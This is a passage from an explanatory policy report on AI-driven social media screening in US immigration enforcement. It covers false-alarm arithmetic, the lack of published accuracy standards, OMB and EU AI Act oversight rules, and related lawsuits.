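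Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, plans to have nearly 30 contractors search social media around the clock. It has bought access to a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, argues that 30 people cannot meaningfully review that many posts. They would see only the posts the software selected, but even those could be too many. If all 30 worked an eight-hour day and each checked 100 posts an hour, they could check 24,000 posts a day. If the software wrongly flagged one post in 100,000, it would produce 80,000 false alarms from 8 billion posts. Starting with names or places would narrow the search and make the task more manageable.

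Review also works better when the person concerned can respond. The man in the Israeli case could at least explain himself during the interrogation. USCIS uses another AI tool to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Applicants don't learn that it has flagged them, and officers need special permission to raise its findings at an interview, according to Mackler. Applicants may therefore never get the chance to clear up even a simple mistake.

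There seem to be no published error rates for the US screening software. In 2017, the DHS inspector general examined three pilot programmes and found that the department had set few criteria for how accurate the screening had to be, according to The Verge's *New watchdog report sheds light on Customs social-media screenings*. In 2021, the White House's Office of Management and Budget rejected an earlier plan to collect account names on immigration forms, partly because DHS had not shown that the names would be useful in practice. The Brennan Center argued in 2025 that DHS still had no evidence that they were useful.

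Officials may have unpublished results, but some of the criteria may be too vague to test. USCIS tells its officers to count support for "anti-American" ideologies heavily against an applicant, and the Brennan Center says the agency has not given concrete guidance on what that means.

Even a harmless post can delay a visa. *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications*, by Cozen O'Connor, a law firm that advises employers, reports that flagged posts and extra reviews have delayed some visas by months. It also describes a larger failure, unrelated to social media, in which automated database checks ended the legal status of more than 1,200 international students. The government reversed those decisions only after lawsuits across the country.

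OMB requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output can be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This includes CBP's social media tool. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the precautions include testing before use, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any tool that did not comply by 3 April 2026.

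DHS published its updated account of these precautions in July, more than three months late. Some entries improved, but CBP downgraded one travel tool from the high-impact category without explanation and deleted its safeguards from the record. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, listed an appeal process as not applicable to another tool. An agency that classifies its own tools can avoid a requirement by reclassifying them, so OMB or an independent auditor would need to check the downgrades.

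Three labour unions are suing the State Department and DHS over what they call a programme to punish disfavoured opinions. Hasan, Poirot and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, say the government has monitored every visa holder and permanent resident in the country. Clayton and Jude reply that the unions have treated separate activities by different agencies as a single programme, and that social media vetting covers a much narrower group. On 1 October 2026, a federal judge let the case proceed, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group whose lawyers represent the unions. The ruling does not settle whether the screening is lawful.

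The two sides also disagree about the role of AI in the best-known arrests. Mackler describes the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist at Columbia University, as an early test of an AI-enabled State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke". Clayton and Jude say officials did not find Khalil or two other permanent residents through any surveillance technology or screening programme. In a separate trial in Boston in 2025, an immigration official testified that analysts worked through thousands of names, mostly from a website that lists pro-Palestinian activists. The Khalil case is therefore poor evidence of the software's errors.

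The Boston case shows why accuracy isn't enough. The judge ruled that officials had unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens for their political speech. When officials target people for opinions they are entitled to express, software that detects those opinions perfectly does more harm than software that often misses them, and careful reviewers make the harm worse.

Monitoring can also affect people whom the software never flags. In a survey by the United Auto Workers, one of the three unions, 217 of 257 respondents who weren't US citizens said they had changed their social media activity because of the surveillance. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be much lower. Still, counts of false alarms don't include this harm. A false alarm also does more harm when it leads someone to open a file on a person than when it leads an officer to call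 a clinic.

### Who publishes an accuracy standard?

None of the procedures described here for outbreaks, incitement or visas sets a minimum precision or recall. The nearest equivalents are Pinterest's test for its language model and Meta's promise to deploy only systems that outperform its existing methods.

A minimum accuracy can help operators decide whether to start using a tool, but it could not justify action against a particular person. At 95% precision, five in every 100 flagged people are innocent, and the figure doesn't identify them. The State Department addresses this by requiring "particularized information", which is evidence about the individual. Operators also need a minimum accuracy, because investigators with a very inaccurate tool will spend most of their time looking into innocent people.

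### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority to do it.

The high-risk list, in Annex III of the Act, covers only some media monitoring. It includes certain police tools, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence or profile people during an investigation. It also includes tools that assess the risk posed by someone entering the EU, or help officials decide visa and asylum applications. The list doesn't include software that searches radio broadcasts for mentions of cholera, or ordinary content moderation. The Act also exempts systems used only for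 military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could search broadcasts for threats without following these rules.

A tool on the list may fall outside the high-risk category if it only prepares material for a human assessment and poses no significant risk. This exception does not apply to tools that profile people. Software that sorts posts by language for police analysts might qualify, but software that uses a person's posts to predict whether they will commit a crime would not.

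These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems on the Annex III list as 2 December 2027.

Other EU laws already restrict automated decisions. Police may not rely on automation alone for a decision that seriously harms someone, unless a law authorises it and gives the person a right to human intervention. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may not rely on automation alone to settle users' complaints. A reviewer who spends a few seconds approving the software's answer might satisfy either law on paper. The AI Act will demand more, because it requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't specify how many errors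 they have to catch.
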